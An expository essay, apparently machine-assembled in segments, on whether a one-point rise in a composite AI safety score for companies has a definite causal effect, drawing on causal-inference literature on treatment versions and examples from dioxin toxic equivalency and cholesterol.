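# Composite safety scores and causal effects: when a one-point rise measures a dose and when it mixes different bundles of mitigations

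## Composite scores, mitigations and causal effects

A composite score is a single number that combines several separate measurements by a stated rule. Statistical offices and research institutes publish such scores for competitiveness, innovation, sustainable development and many other subjects. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a review that found more than 160 of them. In AI safety, composite scores mostly cover mitigations, which are steps that should make harm less frequent or less severe. A company might filter dangerous material out of its training data, run a classifier over its model's outputs, or give staff a channel for reporting problems. The score summarizes the company's bundle, meaning which mitigations it has and how much of each.

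The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3. It gives OpenAI 2.28 and Meta 1.32, a gap of almost one point. A regulator might reasonably ask whether raising Meta's score by that much would reduce incidents, and by how many.

Phrased this way, the question assumes that a point is a causal dose, like a milligram of a drug, so that a one-point increase has the same effect however it comes about. That might be true of some scores. But a company can usually gain a point in several ways, such as testing its models more thoroughly or publishing a better policy on whistleblowing, and there is no obvious reason to expect these to prevent the same amount of harm. If they don't, the one-point gap compares two different bundles of mitigations, and the answer to the regulator depends on which bundle Meta would end up with.

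### Building a score

The OECD sets out ten steps for building a composite score, from defining what it measures to presenting the results. The meaning of a point depends mostly on a few of these steps, in which the builder chooses the components (the items the score adds up, which econometricians call sub-treatments), puts them on a common scale, gives each a weight and combines them. The formula that does all this is called the aggregation rule.

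Hours of testing and a yes or no on a reporting channel can't be added directly, so the builder of a composite score has to convert them to a common scale. One popular method, min-max scaling, subtracts the lowest value in the sample and divides by the range, so that the worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 1. If companies' testing ranges from 100 to 1,100 hours, a company with 600 hours gets 0.5. If a new company then joins the sample with 2,100 hours, the first company's score drops to 0.25, although it still tests for 600 hours. Another method gives fixed marks to bands of the ranking, such as 100 for the top 5 percent, 80 for the next 10 percent, and so on. A tiny improvement that moves a company into a higher band then raises its mark as much as a large one would. Under either method, one unit on a component need not correspond to any fixed amount of work.

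The most common way of combining the scaled components is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a component after scaling, each w is its weight, and the weights usually add up to 1. A weighted sum allows full compensation, which means that a gain on one item can offset a loss on another. The OECD gives the example of two countries measured on inequality, environmental degradation, income per head and unemployment. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. With equal weights both average 6, although living conditions in the two countries would be very different.

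A builder who dislikes this can use the geometric mean, which multiplies the components and takes a root. The lopsided country then gets 2.14 and the even one still gets 6. Improving a low component also raises the score by a larger percentage. If the lopsided country raises one of its 1s to 2, its score goes up by 19 percent, while the same one-unit step raises the even country's score by only 4 percent. The geometric mean weakens compensation but doesn't eliminate it. To rule it out altogether, a builder needs methods that compare countries item by item using only their rank order, which discards information about the size of the differences.

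### What a weight can express

In a weighted sum, the weights set how much of one component can replace another, though people tend to read them as statements of importance. If testing has a weight of 0.4 and disclosure 0.2, a company that adds one unit of testing can give up two units of disclosure and keep the same score. The OECD points out that builders of composite scores often choose weights to reflect importance and then put them into a formula that uses them as trade-offs.

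The source of the weights varies, but most composites weight every item equally. Equal weights can reflect a belief that every item matters equally, but they can also hide the fact that nobody knows the causal relationships well enough to choose better ones. Weighting items equally can also give topics unequal weight. For example, a score with nine items on disclosure and one on testing gives disclosure nine-tenths of the total.

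Other builders of composite scores ask experts to set the weights. In one procedure, each expert divides 100 points among the components, and the average allocations become the weights. The OECD considers this workable for up to ten or twelve components, beyond which experts start to contradict themselves. It is also not always clear what the points measure, since a specialist who thinks governments have neglected ozone may give it extra points because action is urgent, whatever its share of the overall problem.

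Statistical methods, such as principal components analysis, derive weights from the way the components vary together. This is convenient, but a component can get a high weight just because it moves in step with the others, whether or not it does any good. Another method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country whichever weights produce its highest score. On the handbook's running example, a United Nations index of technological achievement, it gives Finland, the United States and Sweden the top score of 1. Under such a rule, a point does not have the same composition in every country.

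These choices change the results. In the same technology index, patents get 17 percent of the weight under one statistical method and 9 percent under a method in which experts compare the items in pairs. South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with weights from the paired comparisons.

Finally, a weight can be an estimate of an effect. A causal reading needs this kind of weight, and researchers can easily assume they have it when they don't. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, explain the difference with three survey questions about health: whether a person had been ill enough to see a doctor in the past year, had been in hospital or disabled in that year, and had been in hospital or disabled in the four years before it. A researcher can treat the three as causes of how healthy people feel. The coefficient on a hospital stay then estimates how much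 a stay changes perceived health when the other two stay fixed. Other things also affect health, so the equation needs an error term. Alternatively, the researcher can weight the three answers and add them up. That equation has no error term, because the researcher has defined the composite as that sum, and its coefficients are "weights rather than structural effects". Bollen and Bauldry call such composites a matter of convenience. These composites can be very useful, but their weights are not evidence of what would happen if somebody changed a component.

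### Effects and mere differences

Epidemiologists and many economists define an effect using potential outcomes, which are the outcomes a person or company would have under each treatment, whether or not they received it. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, introduce the idea with an invented population of twenty Greek gods and their relatives, some of whom receive a heart transplant. The transplant has an effect on Zeus, who would die with it and live without it, but not on Hera, who would live either way. Each person has an outcome Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without, and the individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes both outcomes, since a person either gets the transplant or doesn't.

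Researchers can hope to estimate the average effect, which is the average outcome if everybody received the treatment minus the average outcome if nobody did. Among the twenty, transplants would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. The other eight would fare the same either way. There would be ten deaths whether everybody had a transplant or nobody did, so the average effect is zero.

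In the observed data, however, thirteen of the twenty receive transplants and seven of them die, or 54 percent. Of the seven without transplants, three die, or 43 percent. The higher death rate among recipients more likely reflects how sick they were to begin with than any harm from transplants. This is called confounding, a difference in outcomes that arises because treated and untreated units differed in other ways. It can reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Hernán and Robins give a hypothetical example in which aspirin halves the risk of death, but patients who take it die one and a half times as often as others because doctors prescribe it to those at highest risk.

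The same could easily happen with AI companies. Suppose that filtering training data prevents six incidents a year at any company that does it. A company with a vast number of users would have had 20 incidents without filtering, but it filters and has 14. A small company doesn't filter and has 5. The company that filters has nine more incidents than the one that doesn't, even though filtering prevented six.

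Randomisation deals with this by assigning the treatment by chance. If a coin toss decided which companies filtered, and there were enough companies, both groups would have a similar mix of large and small ones, and the difference in average incidents would be close to six. But companies choose their own mitigations, and those facing the greatest risks may well choose more of them. Anyone who works from published scores therefore has to measure the relevant differences between companies, adjust for them, and hope that nothing important is missing.

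A correlation between a composite and an outcome does not settle any of this. Among OECD countries, the technology index accounts for 47 percent of the variation in income per head, but the OECD notes that technology may make countries rich or rich countries may buy more technology.

### Practices, money and harm

The word "safety" is also ambiguous. "Company A is safer than company B" can mean that A has more mitigations in place, that it spends more on safety, or that its products cause less harm.

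Only practices and money can serve as treatments here. Methodologists disagree about how broad the notion of a treatment should be. Some insist that it must be something a person could manipulate, such as giving a drug. Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020), in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, are more liberal and would admit genetic factors or even sex. They still require a clear definition of the levels under comparison. The narrow view and the liberal one come to the same thing in this case, since harm is the outcome whose change one wants to explain. A board can order the installation of a classifier or approve a larger budget. It cannot order four fewer incidents except by doing something else that brings them about. (Past harm can of course cause things. A bad year may frighten a company into spending more, which is one more source of confounding.)

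Money and practices are also different treatments, since money comes earlier in the causal chain. Goetghebeur and colleagues describe a similar case, a programme to encourage breastfeeding. A health authority can offer the programme, and a mother can take part in it, start breastfeeding, and continue for three months. Each of these is a treatment with its own effect on the baby's weight, and each matters to a different decision-maker. The authority controls only the offer. A safety budget is like the offer because it affects harm through what the company does with it. The effect of a million dollars and the effect of a classifier are therefore different quantities, even when the million pays for the classifier.

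The OECD complains that too many composite indices combine inputs with outputs, as when an innovation index counts both research spending and the new products that result from it. This is a problem for causal questions. If a safety score includes a company's incident record, a fall in incidents automatically raises the score, so correlating the score with incidents partly correlates the incident count with itself. The OECD recommends removing the outcome from the composite before correlating the two. Even then, it matters whether the outcome is harm that occurred or harm that became known, because a good reporting channel may prevent some incidents and reveal others that would have stayed hidden.

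### Three mitigations and eight bundles

A small example shows the problem with points. It leaves out confounding, measurement error and mixed components, and assumes that everyone knows the true effects.

There are three mitigations, and a company either has each one or doesn't. Filtering the training data prevents 6 incidents a year, an output classifier prevents 3, and a staff reporting channel prevents 1. These effects are the same for every company and don't depend on which other mitigations are present, so they add up. The score gives one point for each mitigation present. A geometric mean wouldn't work with yes/no items, because a single missing mitigation would make the score zero. Three yes/no choices make eight possible bundles.

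| Bundle | Score | Incidents prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Filtering | 1 | 6 |
| Classifier | 1 | 3 |
| Reporting channel | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering and classifier | 2 | 9 |
| Filtering and reporting channel | 2 | 7 |
| Classifier and reporting channel | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 3 | 10 |

For a company with none of the three mitigations, one more point would prevent 6, 3 or 1 incidents, depending on which mitigation it adopts. Each number is the effect of a specific action. Neither better data nor randomisation would narrow them down to one, because the only uncertainty in the example is what the company will do. Going from 0 to a score of 2 would prevent 9, 7 or 4 incidents, depending on which two mitigations the company adopts.

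In the language of potential outcomes, a company has a definite outcome under "filtering only" and another under "classifier only", but "a score of 1" doesn't specify either one. Hernán and Robins describe the same problem with body weight. They imagine that Zeus gains 20 kilograms by his fortieth birthday. He dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but has no fatal heart attack before 50 if he gains it by eating more. "A gain of 20 kilograms" is therefore too vague to have a definite outcome, unless one can assume that how he gains the weight makes no difference, which is called treatment-version irrelevance. This assumption fails in the table, where filtering alone and the reporting channel alone both score 1 but one prevents six times as many incidents as the other.

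## When the make-up of a point does not matter

If treatment-version irrelevance held, the regulator could ignore how Meta gains its point. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the assumption a formal definition. They write Yⱼ(a, k) for the outcome that unit j would have at treatment level a under version k. The assumption is that

Yⱼ(a, k) = Yⱼ(a, k′)

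for every unit j, every level a, and any two versions k and k′ of that level. Their running example is surgery. If three surgeons perform the same operation at a hospital, the operation is the treatment and the surgeon is the version. The assumption holds if each patient would fare the same with any of the three.

For a composite score, the level is the score and the version is the bundle of mitigations that produces it. In the example with three mitigations, a score of 1 has three versions. A company that would have 20 incidents a year with no mitigations would have 14 with only filtering, 17 with only a classifier and 19 with only a reporting channel. The assumption requires the company to have the same number of incidents under all three versions.

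Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, define potential outcomes only for bundles, never for the score, because in their view the components do all the causing and the total merely summarises them. They study the time children spend on homework, music lessons, sports and similar activities. Economists commonly regress an outcome on such a total:

Y = α₀ + α₁(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) + error

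The model has a single coefficient, α₁, for all the components. Reading it as the effect of one more hour assumes that an hour of homework has the same effect as an hour of football.

### Consistency and interference

Consistency is one of two related assumptions that often appear alongside this one. Under consistency, if a unit received treatment a, its observed outcome is the outcome it would have under a, so Y = Y(a) whenever A = a. This requires Y(a) to be a single number, but for the company above, Y(1) could be 14, 17 or 19, depending on the bundle.

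VanderWeele and Hernán's remedy is to include the version in the potential outcome, so that Y = Y(a, k) whenever A = a and K = k. This form of consistency can hold even when versions have very different effects. Filtering and a classifier each still have an effect, but there is no longer a single effect of "a score of 1".

The statistician Donald Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, combines several requirements. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, split it into two parts. One is that an exposure has the same effect on a person however the person came to be exposed. In their example, a hypothetical trial assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week, and some cycle on hills while others cycle on flat ground. If some people would lose weight only on the hills, "cycling 30 miles a week" doesn't have a definite outcome for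 them.

The second part of SUTVA is that one person's outcome doesn't depend on what other people receive. Suppose a company's reporting channel exposes a flaw in software that its competitors also use. Those competitors then have fewer incidents, even though their own scores haven't changed. This could happen even if all bundles with the same score worked equally well, so treatment-version irrelevance doesn't rule it out. The term can be confusing because epidemiologists often use "SUTVA" for this second part alone.

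### Weights in proportion to effects

For a weighted sum, it is possible to work out exactly which weights make a point a dose. Suppose the number of incidents prevented is

b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₙsₙ

where sⱼ is the amount of component j and bⱼ is the number of incidents that one unit of it prevents. (This supposes that mitigations don't change each other's effects, which they often do.) The score is

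w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

with positive weights. One more unit of component j adds wⱼ points, so a company that wants to gain exactly one point from component j alone needs 1/wⱼ units of it. Those units prevent bⱼ/wⱼ incidents. For a point to prevent the same number of incidents whichever component it comes from, this ratio must be the same number c for all of them:

bⱼ = c × wⱼ for every j

When this condition holds, the number of incidents prevented is c times the score, whatever the bundle. When it fails for some pair of components i and j, a company can add 1/wᵢ units of i and drop 1/wⱼ units of j without changing its score, but the number of incidents it prevents changes by bᵢ/wᵢ − bⱼ/wⱼ.

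For the make-up of a point not to matter, the score must let one component replace another at the same rate as they replace each other in preventing harm. There is no particular reason to expect this when the weights express importance or come from the correlations between components.

Equal weights fail in the example because filtering prevents 6 incidents, the classifier 3 and the reporting channel 1. Using these numbers as weights fixes the score, since each point then prevents one incident. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would work just as well, with each point preventing ten incidents.

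With yes/no components weighted 6, 3 and 1, no two of the eight bundles have the same score, so each score has only one version and treatment-version irrelevance holds. It would also hold with weights of 100, 10 and 1, but a score of 110 would then be little more than a label for "filtering and classifier". Going from 10 to 11 would prevent one more incident, while going from 10 to 100 would prevent only three more. So a score can satisfy treatment-version irrelevance and still be useless as a measure of amount. Weights proportional to the components' effects, such as 6, 3 and 1, avoid this problem because they also give every point the same effect.

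The condition applies to components after scaling, so a change in scaling can break it. In the earlier example of min-max scaling, adding a newcomer with 2,100 hours of testing raised one unit from 1,000 hours to 2,000. If each hour prevents 0.005 incidents, one unit used to prevent 5 incidents and now prevents 10. The right weight for testing, relative to the other components, therefore doubles, even though each hour of testing has the same effect as before.

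The weights also have to suit the outcome. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that versions can be irrelevant for one outcome and relevant for another. Suppose the regulator also counts leaks of personal data, separately from incidents. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data prevents no leaks, while the classifier and the reporting channel prevent 2 a year each. The repaired score then does badly:

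| Mitigation | Points | Incidents prevented per point | Leaks prevented per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Reporting channel | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Weights of 0, 1 and 1 would work for leaks, but they would ignore the mitigation that prevents the most incidents. No set of weights is proportional to both the effects on incidents (6, 3 and 1) and the effects on leaks (0, 2 and 2). The regulator could publish a separate score for each harm, or decide how bad a leak is compared with an incident. If they are equally bad, the combined effects are 6, 5 and 3, and with weights in those proportions each point represents the same amount of harm prevented. If a leak is half as bad, the combined effects are 6, 4 and 2. A single safety score can therefore measure a dose for overall harm only if its weights include a judgement about how much each harm matters.

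### Every company or the average company

So far, each component has had the same effect at every company. In reality a classifier probably does more for a company with a public chatbot than for one that sells models to a few laboratories. Treatment-version irrelevance allows such differences as long as, within each company, every component has the same effect per point. One company might prevent two incidents per point and another only one. If bᵢⱼ is the effect of component j at company i, the condition is that bᵢⱼ = cᵢ × wⱼ, where cᵢ is the company's effect per point and wⱼ is the component's weight in the score.

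A weaker condition requires only that each component's average effect across companies be proportional to its weight. Suppose that filtering prevents 8 incidents at company A and 2 at company B, while a classifier prevents 2 at A and 8 at B. Each mitigation prevents 5 on average, so equal weights satisfy the weaker condition. If the regulator requires both companies to adopt the same mitigation, the average gain is 5, whichever one it requires. But if the companies choose for themselves, the average gain is 8 when each picks the mitigation that works better for it, and 2 when each picks the other, perhaps because it is cheaper.

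The weaker condition also depends on which companies are in the sample. If three-quarters of them resemble A, the average effects are 6.5 for filtering and 3.5 for a classifier, so equal weights no longer work. In the cycling trial, similarly, if as many people would lose weight only on the hills as only on the flat, the two kinds of ride have the same average effect, even though the result for each person in both groups depends on the terrain.

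*Versions of Treatment* (Lundberg, 2019) describes an intermediate condition in which each unit's outcome may differ between versions but must have the same probability distribution under all of them. This is easier to believe for incidents, which depend partly on luck. Two bundles might each give a company an expected 14 incidents a year, even if in a given year one would have led to 12 and the other to 15.

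Analysts can easily mistake differences between bundles for differences between companies. Caetano and colleagues give the example of an extra year of schooling, which for the same student could mean choosing a five-year engineering degree over a four-year economics degree, or something else entirely. If the measured benefit of a year varies, some of the variation may come from what people studied rather than who they were. Similarly, if a point appears to help some companies more than others, the reason may be that the companies adopted different mitigations to earn it.

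### Dioxins

Toxicologists have built a composite score for mixtures of dioxins and similar compounds that comes close to meeting the proportionality condition. Dioxins and furans are by-products of combustion and industry. Polychlorinated biphenyls, or PCBs, served as coolants in transformers and other electrical equipment, and some of them act on the body much as dioxins do. People take in mixtures of these compounds, mostly through food, so a single number for the whole mixture is useful.

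*Evaluation of relative effect potencies (REPs) for dioxin-like compounds* explains that each compound has a toxic equivalency factor, which expresses its potency relative to TCDD, the most potent dioxin, whose factor is 1. A mixture's toxic equivalent is the sum of its compounds' concentrations, each multiplied by that compound's factor. A given amount of a compound with a factor of 0.1 counts as one-tenth of that amount of TCDD.

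These weights are meant to be ratios of effects, as the proportionality condition requires. There is also a biological reason to expect them to work. *Relative Effect Potency Estimates of Dioxin-like Activity* lists two prerequisites. The toxic effects must all occur through the same protein, the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, and the compounds in a mixture must act additively. Under this kind of additivity, which toxicologists call dose addition, each compound behaves like a more or less diluted form of the others. Where both prerequisites hold, it shouldn't matter which compounds make up a picogram of toxic equivalent. Researchers treat the total as a single exposure in studies such as *Mixture Effects of Metals, PCBs, Dioxins, and Furans on Liver Function*.

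The factors themselves are estimates, and they change. The World Health Organization (WHO) used to set them by expert consensus. In 2022 its panel fitted a statistical model to a database almost twice the size of the previous one. EFSA (2025), the European Food Safety Authority, compared the old and new values, including these:

| Compound | 2005 factor | 2022 factor |
|---|---|---|
| PCB-126 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
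| PCB-169 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| PCB-81 | 0.0003 | 0.006 |
| PCB-77 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| OCDD (a dioxin) | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Eight mono-ortho PCBs | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

Some of these changes are large. With the 2005 factors, 3 picograms of PCB-126 and 1,000 picograms of PCB-81 each come to 0.3 picograms of toxic equivalent. With the 2022 factors, they come to 0.15 and 6 picograms, a fortyfold difference. If the new factors are right, researchers who used the old ones treated very different doses as equal.

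For ordinary diets the effect is smaller. According to the testing company Agrolab, switching to the new factors lowered EFSA's estimates of exposure through food by about 27 to 35 percent, without any change in what people ate. Safety limits have to change along with the factors. EFSA's 2018 limit was 2 picograms of toxic equivalent per kilogram of body weight per week, and the UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT) reports that a November 2025 draft would reduce it to 0.6. The two limits use different units, so the change is not simply a 70 percent cut in permitted exposure.

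Critics have also questioned how the factors are estimated. *The 2022 revised WHO TEFs for dioxins and dioxin-like chemicals* argues for using species-specific information when assessing risks to humans. Weights estimated from rat data will be wrong for people if the compounds' relative potencies differ between the two species.

Impure samples are another problem. The US National Research Council's *Toxic Equivalency Factors* explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) left eight mono-ortho PCBs out of its dioxin reassessment because many supposedly pure samples contained small amounts of much more potent PCBs. Under WHO's 2005 factors, a sample containing 0.03 percent PCB-126 would show a potency of 0.00003 from that contaminant alone, equal to the factor assigned to the mono-ortho PCBs.

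EPA recommends the 2005 factors for all effects, which assumes that the compounds have the same relative potencies for every kind of harm. A finding on semen quality casts some doubt on this assumption. *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins* (2018), the assessment behind EFSA's earlier limit, relied on a study that sampled boys' blood at age nine. The assessment based a threshold for harm on toxic equivalents from dioxins and furans. Semen quality had no association with the total when it also included equivalents from PCBs.

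If a toxic equivalent were the same dose from either source, I would expect the fuller total to predict harm at least as well. The 2005 factors may have overstated the potency of PCBs for this outcome, which would fit the later halving of the factor for PCB-126. But measurement error or confounding could produce the same pattern, and COT had reservations about the study, so I would not put much weight on it either way.

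### Cholesterol

The make-up of a point does matter for total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that the total combines LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease in the example, with HDL cholesterol, which prevents it.

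Each part is either low or high. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. The risks of heart disease are as follows:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

A person's risk could fall to 10 percent or double to 80 percent when their total rises from low to medium. No positive weights could fix this total, because its two parts have opposite effects. Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention on such a variable ambiguous, and they suggest that an honest answer about its effect would be the whole range, or "can't tell".

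A randomised trial wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. If the trial drug raised HDL, participants with medium totals would have a 10 percent risk, and the researchers couldn't tell from the results that another drug with the same effect on the total might produce an 80 percent risk.

Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that the risk is 10 percent when both parts are low, 30 percent when only one is high, and 80 percent when both are. The total now determines the risk, regardless of which part is high. The first step adds 20 percentage points and the second adds 50, but the effects of a dose can be unequal in this way too. The same total remains ambiguous for another disease in the example, which depends only on HDL. Its risk is 20 percent when HDL is low and 90 percent when HDL is high, and HDL can be either when the total is medium.

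Two unrelated substances would have exactly equal effects only by a remarkable coincidence. Many methods for discovering causes from data assume that such coincidences don't occur. This assumption is known as faithfulness, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax it to allow for their second set of numbers. Dioxins share a receptor, which could explain why their effects stay in fixed proportions, but data filtering and a staff reporting channel have no comparable link. Someone could still choose weights to match their effects, but only after measuring those effects.

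### Whether vague treatments have effects

Methodologists disagree about what to say when versions of a treatment lead to different outcomes. In 2009 Stephen Cole and Constantine Frangakis, and then Tyler VanderWeele, argued in *Epidemiology* that consistency is a substantive assumption and introduced notation for versions to make it explicit. VanderWeele coined the term "treatment-variation irrelevance".

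Miguel Hernán's 2016 article "Does water kill?" examines vague causal claims through the London cholera epidemic of 1854, which the physician John Snow traced to contaminated water. As Lundberg retells it, "drinking water kills" is too vague to be definitely true or false. One has to specify how much somebody drank, from which pump and on which days, whether they had rehydration treatment afterwards, and what they would have drunk otherwise. Hernán recommends adding details "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

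Hernán and his colleague Sarah Taubman had earlier made the same complaint about obesity. They argued that mortality may depend on how a person gains or loses weight, so "the effect of obesity" isn't well defined until somebody specifies the intervention.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl rejects this. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, he argues that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals, so it can't fail. If different ways of losing weight have different side effects, he says, researchers should include those side effects in their causal model. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, adds that the effect of obesity is what would happen if nature changed a person's obesity and left everything else as it was. No doctor can do this, but he thinks the quantity is still meaningful and often the one scientists want.

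Pearl's best example is air pressure. It makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride, even though nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, each of which may have side effects. Pearl also argues that under Hernán's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, although doctors measure it because it has effects.

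This seems to me a good reply for pressure, but it doesn't work for an arbitrary composite score. A tyre's wall responds to pressure, whatever produced it, whereas incidents respond to filters and classifiers, and nothing in a company responds to the sum that an outside organisation computes from them. Pearl himself says that obesity should ideally be a vector of many factors, and that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for it. He also says that instructions that leave part of the action open, such as "paint the wall red or blue", yield a range of values unless we make further assumptions. "Raise the score from 0 to 1" is such an instruction. In the example it means "filter, or install a classifier, or open a reporting channel", and the range is 1 to 6 incidents.

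Hernán and Pearl disagree about obesity, but they should agree that a regulator has to ask about the score's components. Hernán would say that the score's effect is undefined until somebody names the bundle of mitigations behind it, and Pearl would put that bundle in the model rather than the score.

VanderWeele (2018) argues that an intervention must be specified in enough detail to fix the outcome in question, or at least its probability distribution. Details that don't affect the outcome can stay open. This is sensible, but the problem remains for individual components, because "a classifier" also has versions. One company's classifier might catch nine-tenths of dangerous outputs and another's only half. Caetano and colleagues therefore require components to be defined narrowly enough for each to have a definite effect. Schwartz and colleagues think that hidden versions are present to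 some extent in every study, and that narrower definitions reduce the problem but make results harder to generalise.

### Comparing bundles with equal scores

Under treatment-version irrelevance, only the score matters, so companies with the same score should have similar outcomes whatever their bundles. Researchers can check whether they do. In the second cholesterol example, people with a medium total have the same risk of heart disease whether their HDL or their LDL is high. In the first example, their risk is either 10 or 80 percent, depending on which is high.

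In the example with equal weights, a researcher would take the companies that score 1 and compare those that filter with those that have a classifier or a reporting channel. When exact ties are rare, the researcher can regress the outcome on the separate components and test whether the coefficients, each divided by its component's weight, are equal. This test needs a lot of data and is impossible with fewer companies than components.

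The comparison also assumes no selection, meaning that companies with the same score but different bundles would have had similar outcomes under the same bundle. Otherwise two equally good bundles can look very different, just as the company with a vast number of users had more incidents with filtering than the small company had without it.

Selection can also hide a real difference. Suppose the companies that filter would otherwise have had 15 incidents, and those that install a classifier would have had 12. Filtering prevents 6 and the classifier prevents 3, so both groups have 9. The score passes the test even though filtering prevents twice as many incidents as the classifier.

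Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, study this problem in general. They put two detailed states in the same causal class if setting a system to either one would produce the same distribution of outcomes. Their example uses simulated neurons that respond to images of bars. The exact position of a bar doesn't affect the neurons' response, so "contains a horizontal bar" is a legitimate cause even though it covers many different images. Using experimental data from 10,000 images, their algorithm recovered the four causal classes: a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither.

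The same method shows how much detail a safety score can discard without losing information about a given outcome. The eight bundles in the example each prevent a different number of incidents, so each forms its own class, and a score that merges any of them loses information. For leaks there are only three classes, because every bundle prevents 0, 2 or 4. A score that counts the classifier and the reporting channel but ignores filtering would be enough for the regulator to work out how many leaks a bundle prevents.

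Without an experiment, researchers can only group states by the outcomes they observe. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, in general, states with the same observed distribution of outcomes also have the same causal effects, but confounding can make states with the same causal effects differ in their observed outcomes. This suggests that passing the equal-score test is stronger evidence for a score than failing it is evidence against one.

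I would be careful about applying the theorem to companies, however. It excludes exact coincidences, such as both groups ending up with 9 incidents. It also concerns whole distributions, which nobody can estimate from a dozen companies. In a small sample, a rough coincidence is enough to hide a difference. Such a coincidence may not be very unlikely, since companies that face the greatest risks have the most reason to choose the strongest mitigations.

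Randomisation would make companies with different bundles comparable only if it assigned the bundles themselves. If a regulator ordered a randomly chosen group of companies to reach a score of 1 but let them choose the mitigation, it could learn the order's average effect. However, the companies that chose filtering might still differ in other ways from those that chose a classifier, so comparing them would be no more trustworthy than without randomisation.

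## Reading a score as an average over existing bundles

Even if bundles with the same score work differently, a researcher can compare the average number of incidents at companies that score 1 and companies that score 0. The difference can be an average of the bundles' real effects, though it isn't the effect of a point. VanderWeele and Hernán work out which average it is and what a researcher has to assume to get it.

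The average effect of a score depends on how common each bundle is. According to *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), setting a total to some value has no definite effect until someone specifies how the components are distributed. In data on real companies, that distribution comes from the bundles they have chosen.

### When the treatment comes first

VanderWeele and Hernán begin with cases in which the treatment comes before its version, as when a patient decides to have surgery and then gets a surgeon. Some surgeons are better than others, but a patient who can't choose the surgeon will want to know how surgery turns out on average. The average is also useful to a health system, because its best surgeon can't perform every operation.

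To define this average, let K(1) be the surgeon a patient would get if they had surgery. The patient's outcome under surgery is then Y(1, K(1)), and the overall effect is

E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))]

where E means the average over everybody. Theorem 3 in their article shows that researchers can estimate this in the usual way, by comparing treated and untreated people with the same covariates. They don't need to know who had which surgeon.

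They do need the right covariates. These include ordinary confounders, such as the severity of the illness, and common causes of the treatment and its version, even if those causes affect the outcome only through the treatment and its version. For example, a patient's health plan might influence both whether they have surgery and which surgeon they get.

VanderWeele and Hernán give a numerical example with two health plans, each covering half the population. Under plan A, 20 percent of people have surgery, and 42 percent of those patients get surgeon 1. Under plan B, 60 percent have surgery, and 72 percent of them get surgeon 1. If the outcome is recovery, its probability under either plan is 50 percent without surgery, 70 percent with surgeon 1 and 90 percent with surgeon 2.

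If everybody had surgery, 57 percent would get surgeon 1 and 78.6 percent would recover, so the true effect is 28.6 percentage points. But three-quarters of the people who have surgery are on plan B, whose patients are more likely to get the weaker surgeon. Only 77.1 percent of surgical patients recover, so a comparison that ignores the plans gives an effect of 27.1 points. Adjusting for the plan corrects this. Randomising surgery would too, because the plan could no longer influence who had it.

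More narrowly, the 27.1 points do measure how much surgery helped the patients who had it. Researchers can estimate that benefit without adjusting for the health plan, as long as there is only one version of not having surgery.

A regulator's order to reach a score of 1 is like surgery in that the company gets the order first and then picks a mitigation. Suppose members of a trade association are more likely than other companies to adopt a mitigation, and members that adopt one are more likely to choose filtering. Membership then corresponds to the health plan. Unless researchers adjust for it, they will overestimate how many incidents the whole industry would prevent by moving from 0 to 1.

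### When the bundle comes first

With a published score the order is reversed. A company adopts its mitigations, and an outside organisation then computes a score from them. VanderWeele and Hernán analyse this as coarsening, in which a researcher replaces a detailed variable with a cruder one. Their example is a researcher who records how many minutes a day people exercise and then sorts them into those who do at least 30 minutes and those who do less. "At least 30 minutes" has versions such as 30, 31 and 32 minutes. (The order can be debatable. One could also see exercise as a decision to pass the 30-minute mark, followed by a decision about how far to go beyond it.)

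For a composite score, let K be a company's bundle, A its score, Y its number of incidents and L the covariates. A researcher who compares scores of a+1 and a, adjusting for the covariates, computes

Σₗ E[Y | A = a+1, l] P(l) − Σₗ E[Y | A = a, l] P(l)

Theorem 8 shows that, if the effect of the bundle is unconfounded given the covariates, this equals

Σₗ Σₖ E[Y(k) | l] P(k | a+1, l) P(l) − Σₗ Σₖ E[Y(k) | l] P(k | a, l) P(l)

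Here Y(k) is the outcome under bundle k, and P(k | a, l) is the share of companies with score a and covariates l that have that bundle. The theorem is for a variable split into two groups, but the same argument works for more than two.

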